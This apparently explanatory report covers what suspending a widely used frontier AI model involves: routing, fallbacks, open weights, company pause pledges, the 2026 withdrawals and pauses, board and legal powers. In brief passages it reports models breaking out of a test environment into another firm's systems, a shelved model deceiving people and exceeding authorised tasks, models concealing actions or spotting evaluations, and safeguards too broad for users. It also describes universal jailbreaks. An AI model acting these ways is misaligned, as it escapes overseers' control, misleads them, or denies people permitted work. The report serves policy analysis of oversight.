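# Suspending a Widely Used Frontier AI Model: What It Would Take in Practice

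## What it means to suspend a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Frontier models answer questions in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write software, and carry out long tasks inside other companies' products. Suspending one means cutting off access to it after release, with the possibility of restoring it later.

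Companies have pulled AI models before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that neither had been up long enough for many other products to depend on it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a US government order. The withdrawal involved a commercial model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

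By December 2026, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million were paying for it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that the rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion took two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with individual accounts use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Earlier in the year, the company said that its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported.

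Use at work is more uneven. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to the polling firm Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other industries.

These figures show only roughly how many people would lose access in a suspension. ChatGPT runs on more than one model, and Gallup asks about AI of every kind, so both counts include people who wouldn't notice if a particular model were suspended. But a survey of employees misses software that calls a model automatically.

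### Four acts that people call pausing

A training pause stops the development of a model that users do not yet have, so no existing service changes. The company bears the loss, with chips sitting idle and competitors gaining on it, which helps explain why companies are reluctant to pause alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing to mean that it would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

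Withholding a release comes later, when the company has a working model and decides not to offer it. Customers miss an improvement but keep what they have. The company's own staff may still use the model, so withholding it prevents misuse by outsiders but doesn't remove any danger it poses inside the company.

Suspending a deployed model means withdrawing it completely from everyone. A restriction removes only part of the service, for example by refusing certain subjects or shutting out certain customers.

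A company can do any one of these without the others. It could keep a promise to stop training and still sell a dangerous model for years, or it could suspend that model while training its successor.

### How a request reaches a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in files that a company can copy like any others. To put a model into service, the company loads copies onto inference servers, machines with specialised chips that compute replies to requests. A popular model runs on many of these servers at once, often in several data centres.

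Software reaches the servers through an API (application programming interface), an address that accepts requests in a fixed format. Each request carries the user's text, a key that identifies the customer, and the name of a model. The company's systems check the key and the customer's usage limits, and may run the text through a safety filter. A routing layer then looks up the model's name and passes the request to a server that holds that model's weights. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the company can point at a newer version without the customer changing any code.

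A company could suspend a model quickly by changing how requests for it are routed. The weights stay where they are, but requests return an error or go to a different model. The company can restore service by changing the routing back, provided that the servers are still free and still hold the weights.

People reach a frontier model through the company's own app or API, a cloud platform, or another firm's product, and most never deal with the API directly. Software developers can get Claude from Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry and build it into their products, according to the investment research site Sacra. Amazon sells Claude to its own corporate customers through Bedrock, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a hospital or a bank may use the model every day under an agreement with Amazon. Someone using a shop's help chat may not know which model is replying.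 O'Brien and colleagues note that model developers find these indirect users harder to identify than paying customers.

Suspending a model also interrupts agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and use each answer to choose their next step. Agents may edit files, run code or send messages as they work. Someone chatting with a model loses a reply when it is suspended, but an agent can stop halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another.

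### Degrees of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues list twenty measures a developer can take against a deployed model, from blocking one account to destroying the model. A simpler scale has five steps of increasing severity: blocking a subject, limiting who has access, sending requests to a weaker model, full suspension, and permanent retirement.

To block a subject, the company uses a filter, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and draft answers and stops those about, say, growing a dangerous pathogen. Users who ask about other subjects keep full service. But sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Broader filters can stop more of these attackers, but they also refuse more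 innocent requests. Anthropic concedes that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

Limiting access keeps the model running for approved customers only. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5 this way, restricting it to partners in its Glasswing security programme while offering Fable 5 to everyone. The method works only if the company can tell customers apart. The government's order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from the two models, but Anthropic concluded that it had to disable them for all customers to be sure of complying.

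The company can also route all requests, or only those on risky subjects, to a weaker model, called the fallback model. Users keep a working product of lower quality, which may be fine for drafting an email but much less so for checking a drug interaction. If the company doesn't tell users about the switch, they have no reason to start double-checking the answers.

In a full suspension, nobody outside the company can reach the model through any channel. Requests for it either fail or go to a fallback. The company keeps the weights, and users can reasonably ask when the model will return.

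Permanent retirement, unlike suspension, withdraws a model with no plan to restore it. Companies routinely retire old models, usually with enough notice for customers to move, but a retirement after a safety failure might come with no notice. The company can still reverse the decision or study what went wrong if it keeps the weights, but not if it deletes every copy.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

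All five steps depend on the developer controlling the weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published them, and anyone who downloads the files can run the model on their own servers without the developer's routing or filters. The developer can take down the download page and ask hosting firms to stop offering the model, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable". *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, warns that users can also retrain the model to get round its built-in safeguards. Misuse is also harder to trace, according to the research institute IISD's summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

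The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many users rent, so a few large hosting firms might end a good deal of casual use by cooperating with a suspension. Their cooperation would do little to stop an attacker who has a private copy and the machines to run it.

Open weights also limit what a company can achieve by suspending a closed model. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If a company suspends a model to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, a downloadable model may have the same capability after about that long. Several months could be enough time to repair a known set of software flaws, but is unlikely to be enough to prepare for a new biological threat. The lag matters much less when the problem is a fault specific to the suspended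 model, because other developers' models may not share it.

### How much has to be switched off

Suspensions come in three sizes, which differ in what they leave for users to fall back on.

| Size | What goes offline | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-model suspension | One model | The same company's older models, and other companies' models |
| Whole-provider suspension | All of one company's models | Other companies' models |
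| Multi-provider suspension | The leading models of several companies at once | Weaker models, models from companies outside the suspension, and open-weight models |

The June 2026 suspension covered Anthropic's newest model, and the company's other models stayed available throughout. Whether a suspension of that scope is enough depends on what has gone wrong.

One plausible reason to suspend a model is a severe misuse route, a dependable way for users to get the model's help with something very harmful, such as a cyberattack. AI systems can write harmful code and find software flaws for criminals to exploit, and one AI agent outscored at least 95% of the teams at a big hacking contest in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, are too common for an isolated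 one to justify a suspension. The case is much stronger when a jailbreak works across many kinds of request, opens up a serious capability and spreads faster than the company can patch it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find jailbreaks this broad, known as "universal" jailbreaks.

If only the newest model has the dangerous capability, withdrawing that model cuts off attackers' access to the capability. If competitors' models have it too and the same trick works on them, attackers can switch to those models, and only a suspension across multiple providers would stop them.

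The other plausible reason is dangerous behaviour discovered after release. For example, a company might find that its model conceals actions from the people supervising it. Testing before release can miss this because some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's summary also notes. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that customers also connect released models to tools and systems that no test included, which can lead to unexpected behaviour after release.

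A fault of this sort may also affect older models, because companies often reuse data and training methods from one generation to the next. If it does, falling back on an older model would put the same behaviour back into service. A company that could not rule this out would have grounds for a whole-provider suspension, withdrawing all its models, even though this is far more disruptive and the evidence about each model would be weaker.

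### Three times to measure

The time to decide runs from the first credible evidence of danger to the order to withdraw the model. The time to switch off runs from that order until the last channel stops serving the model. The time to recover runs from then until the model, or a repaired version, is back in service. Many users will have moved to a fallback model well before service resumes, and some may never return to it.

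The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday in June 2026, and the company disabled both models late that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 returned to the platforms Anthropic controls on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Disabling the models took hours, while restoring Fable 5 to those platforms took nearly three weeks. The time taken to decide is harder for outsiders to measure because it starts with evidence that a company or government may hold privately.

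The danger continues until people decide to suspend the model and engineers switch it off, and the disruption to users lasts through the recovery. A faster decision shortens the danger but leaves less time to check the evidence, which makes the company more likely to withdraw a model that was safe to leave running.

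## What AI companies have promised about pausing

A pause commitment is a company's published statement that it will stop training a model, withhold it or withdraw it under stated conditions. Companies usually put these commitments in a safety framework, their published policy on catastrophic risk. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more have joined since.

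Twelve companies had safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. METR counts a policy as setting deployment conditions if the company commits to stop deploying models that reach dangerous capabilities before safeguards are in place. A company could often keep this commitment just by holding back a release. Rehearsing a pause was not among the nine elements METR compared.

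Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute has a position in this debate, since it called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, but its description of Anthropic's change matches the company's own documents.

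### The frameworks compared

| Company and framework | Trigger | Action promised | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that can automate AI research, plus conditions about competitors | Delay until there is a strong safety argument, or until safeguards match competitors' | Development and deployment, with no explicit promise to withdraw a released model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases |
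| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025, under revision) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Release and development | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Critical capability levels", for example in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Safeguards and a written safety case | Release, with possible updates afterwards | An internal "governance function" |
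| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Threat scenarios in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control | Safeguards strong enough for the planned kind of release | Mainly release | Meta's management |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | An imminent threat of catastrophe | The company may temporarily shut a system down | Running systems | xAI's management |
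| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | A serious risk that the company cannot reduce enough | Pause development and deployment | Development and deployment | Executive officers |

xAI comes closest to describing a suspension, but it only says that it "may" shut a system down. The Future of Life Institute gave its framework a D and found no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment. Microsoft's wording is firmer, though pausing "deployment" could mean either delaying a launch or withdrawing a model from customers.

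Meta has softened its wording. In its earlier framework, which METR quotes, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached critical risk if the company could not reduce that risk. Under the April 2026 framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta decides whether to release a model by asking which safeguards would meaningfully reduce the risk.

People inside each company decide whether to pause a model. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of the executives. Executives' control over the decision matters more for a suspension than for a delayed launch, because they are also responsible for the revenue the model already brings in.

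Companies also publish separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU rules, mainly covers models the company has already deployed externally. Governments' power to force a withdrawal is separate from these promises.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic once explicitly promised to withdraw a deployed model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, it had to apply a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

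If Anthropic couldn't apply the ASL-3 protections immediately, it would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It might block some answers, send questions on a risky subject to a less capable model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If these measures fell short, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold. Anthropic could bring the original model back once it met the ASL-3 standard.

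Those few lines sketched a suspension, with a trigger, a fallback model and a condition for return. Anthropic also promised to write procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks, including "restricting access in safety emergencies". It would then run exercises to check that it was ready.

Anthropic's promise was weaker than it sounds in summary. The company promised to act "promptly" but set no specific deadline, and it expected to need the stronger step only rarely. It would choose whichever sufficiently safe interim measure changed the service least for customers. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

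In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0, which it describes in its changelog as a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) requires the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

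Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and sees clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

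Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and it made clear in its April update that it remains free to do so. But customers, regulators and its own staff can't tell from this when to expect a pause.

The definition of "highly capable" also excludes a released model that cannot automate AI research, even if users find a reliable way to get its help with a biological weapon. Anthropic still promises to keep protections against this at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. But it no longer says it will withdraw the model if those protections fail and it can't repair them.

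Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also no longer requires anyone to rehearse a pause. It lists eight governance measures, including a channel for staff to report violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but none of them is a rehearsal. Anthropic does plan to attack its own safeguards in search of jailbreaks, which is useful but doesn't test its ability to withdraw a model once someone has found a jailbreak.

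The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, may contain a replacement. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework covers the company's response to safety incidents. The announcement doesn't mention withdrawing a model or practising a withdrawal. A withdrawal clause would be more binding in the framework than in the voluntary policy, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

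### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone reduces only its own share. If careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the frontier models they need for safety research, and with them some of their influence on policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to plan for.

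Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute call the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks across the board. A pause commitment is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep. If a company can revise the promise as competition intensifies, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they supported slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together on terms they could verify. The institute notes that none of them offered to go first, and that they did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The critics also have a point that the companies may never stop if each waits for the others.

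Anthropic has committed to match its competitors when they invest in safety, and it can argue that such conditional promises give them a reason to do so. But it must first know what they are doing, and it admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Because these promises depend on competitors' private safety work, they are hard for Anthropic to apply and even harder for outsiders to check.

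The argument about competition also applies most strongly to long training pauses, because a company can continue its research while a model is suspended. If the fault is specific to one model, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, withdrawing that model removes the danger whatever competitors do. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have offered a weaker model in its place, which would have preserved some service for customers and some income for the company.

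Competitors matter more when their models offer the same dangerous help, but Anthropic could have attached conditions only to its promise about these shared dangers and kept an unconditional promise for faults specific to its own models. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic dropped a broad promise to hold its risks to a fixed level, but not why it dropped the exercises, which take few resources and give competitors no advantage.

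### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons after unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and after early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

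OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure and test its research systems and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

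OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then checked these jobs one at a time and restarted those that met the new security rules. Each job needed its own decision and engineering work before it could resume. Many jobs involving Astra remained paused in mid-August, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first.

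Fortune reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" level, and OpenAI had judged on 7 August that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence so far that a company will keep such a commitment when it delays the company's own products.

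The clause itself may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced the pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new rules could be stricter or looser, but when a company revises a threshold just as a model reaches it, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the company has kept its word.

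OpenAI also created a rule for stopping work at short notice. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People still decide whether to pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

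By November OpenAI had added faster controls. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Published figures for how long a shutdown takes are rare, and this one applies only to OpenAI's own research systems.

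Anthropic also paused training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

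None of these decisions took a product away from users, so no hospital had to change its software and nobody had to find computing power for millions of redirected requests. OpenAI has shown that its leaders will accept a delay and that its engineers can stop research jobs quickly, but neither company has yet withdrawn a widely used model because of its own pause commitment.

### Pausing together

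Companies that won't pause alone could agree in advance to pause together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers first test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development work and tells the others, who pause related work. The companies then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

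Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Each company could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. Companies could sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could hire a single auditor to test everyone's models and all agree to pause if any model fails. Or a government could require both the tests and the pauses.

The main legal obstacle to a joint pause is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading AI companies agreed to withhold products together, a regulator or customer could call it a cartel, since companies that jointly limit supply can also keep prices high. A safety purpose does not automatically make such an agreement lawful. A voluntary pause that each company decides on independently carries less legal risk, but gives each company less reason to expect that the others will stop. A legal requirement to pause would remove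 most of the problem, but a government would have to be willing to impose it.

Alaga and Schuett were writing about research and development, and coordination would be harder for models already in use. If one jailbreak worked on several companies' models, the first company to discover it would need to warn its competitors within hours, without revealing the method to attackers. The companies would then have to withdraw their models at about the same time.

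By autumn 2026, OpenAI was also asking governments to help. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter. OpenAI wants labs to act collectively while governments change the labs' incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. It promised concrete proposals soon.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure for an industry-wide agreement to limit AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to each fragment of a test text, based on the fragments before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the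 exponential of the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes a plan by OpenAI's Pachocki to set limits on loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next fragment of text. Labs would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began to solve open mathematical problems. If the company uses natural logarithms, perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty about the next fragment, has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

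On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become, with adequate safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". According to The Rupture Brief, they named no outside body to check whether labs kept to the limits.

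Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining why they can't be compared with OpenAI's. Each lab tests its models on its own private code, so the same score can mean different things. A shared test text would fix that, but it would have to stay out of every lab's training data, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

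Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to fix, is that if labs capped pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Perplexity measures pretraining, but much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which would at least allow independent checks on an agreement.

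Even a reliable measure of this kind would govern only the next model. A released model's perplexity does not change when someone finds a serious jailbreak, so a limit on perplexity would never trigger its withdrawal. An agreement that covered suspensions would need to specify what evidence from real use obliges a company to act, and who can require it to do so when its executives disagree.

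## Who can order a suspension, and who can prevent one

A suspension starts with a warning, which can come from several sources. The company's own testers may find a fault, or staff who monitor misuse may see customers exploiting one. Outside researchers and governments also find faults. Whoever has the evidence may be unwilling to show it to the people who must act on it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, US officials told Anthropic in June 2026 about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said it received no detailed written support for their concern.

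Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment, and tell the board afterwards. The company also promises to notify the board promptly if it substantiates a staff report of a breach that involves a material safety risk.

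This process suits scheduled decisions better than emergencies, such as a jailbreak discovered outside working hours. The policy doesn't name anyone who may withdraw a released model without a meeting. The chief executive presumably can, and unpublished procedures may give on-call engineers the same authority, but customers and regulators can't check. The nearest published equivalent is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches, which doesn't cover withdrawing a model from customers.

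### Boards, trustees and founders

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can overrule that decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business. It is less clear whether the committee's power to halt releases extends to models already released.

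Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses four of its seven directors. The trustees can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. The veto in Anthropic's policy is narrower. The Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. In other cases the trustees' main power is to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but switching off a model this way would be slow.

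Even the narrow veto applies only when Anthropic wants to "move forward". Nobody has to sign anything for a released model to stay in service between reports, so it stays on if nobody acts.

The board could instruct the chief executive to withdraw a model. In October 2026, its safety and risk committee had two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters story, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Shortly before the company went public, one board seat was empty and the chief executive could break ties, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the six directors had split evenly over a suspension the chief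 executive opposed, he could have blocked it.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public shareholders' votes, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share gives the founders no direct control over whether a model runs. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so trustees who forced a suspension against the wishes of both groups might soon lose their power.

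A board can have the formal power to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, but a board that suspended a profitable model against the chief executive's wishes could face the same opposition.

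### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore suspend a profitable model without having to show that this maximises profit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the directors have wide leeway in deciding what benefits society, so they can also defend keeping the model running.

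Few outsiders could challenge either choice. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance these interests, but members of the public can't. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year to enforce the Trust's terms.

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock, so staff who might otherwise press for a suspension could lose money from one. Securities law, however, gives the company a reason to suspend, because it risks a fraud claim if it assures investors that its safeguards work while holding evidence that they don't.

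Executives also have a political reason to play down danger. Anthropic told investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). According to Kahn, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued after the June order that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it. If candour about danger leads to a shutdown order, other companies may describe their evidence of it more mildly.

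Sharma recommends deciding in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and recording the reasons for any override before a release goes ahead. He also wants finance chiefs to estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. For a model already in service, they would also have to count lost sales and customers who leave.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

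The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a released model off the market. *Article 93* of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" if the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

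Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses its request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, a 3% fine would equal about six weeks of European sales, so it might decide that the fine was cheaper than a longer withdrawal.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. Because the breach must be of the AI Act, a company that had met all its duties under the Act but was surprised by a new jailbreak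 could contest the order.

For most products, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers items customers already have. With a model that runs on the company's servers, cutting off access does both. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a company could block users there and keep offering the model elsewhere. That would protect Europeans from harmful medical advice given by the model, but not from malware that an attacker outside the EU uses it to write.

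The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts a similar duty on companies, which can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks become unacceptable. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Anthropic therefore still has a withdrawal commitment in Europe, although it removed the explicit one from its own policy. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the company is the first to judge whether a model's risks are unacceptable.

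### Export controls as an off switch

The June 2026 order was the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. Export controls limit who may receive sensitive goods, software and technology. They also cover "deemed exports", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and to foreign staff at its American customers, including those who used the model through another program.

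The government can impose export controls quickly because the main statute exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. But export controls are a poor fit for a safety decision. They regulate who receives a technology, so an American criminal could lawfully have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality. They generally don't cover software that its developer has already published, so most open-weight models are excluded. The statute also has no test for when an AI model is too dangerous to run or safe enough to return.

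Companies also have grounds to dispute whether the law applies. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, the Commerce Department treated some remote use of computing power and software as a service rather than an export. A court might decide that access to a frontier model is different, but a company would have to comply until the court ruled. According to Kahn, Anthropic said it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

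### What American safety laws leave out

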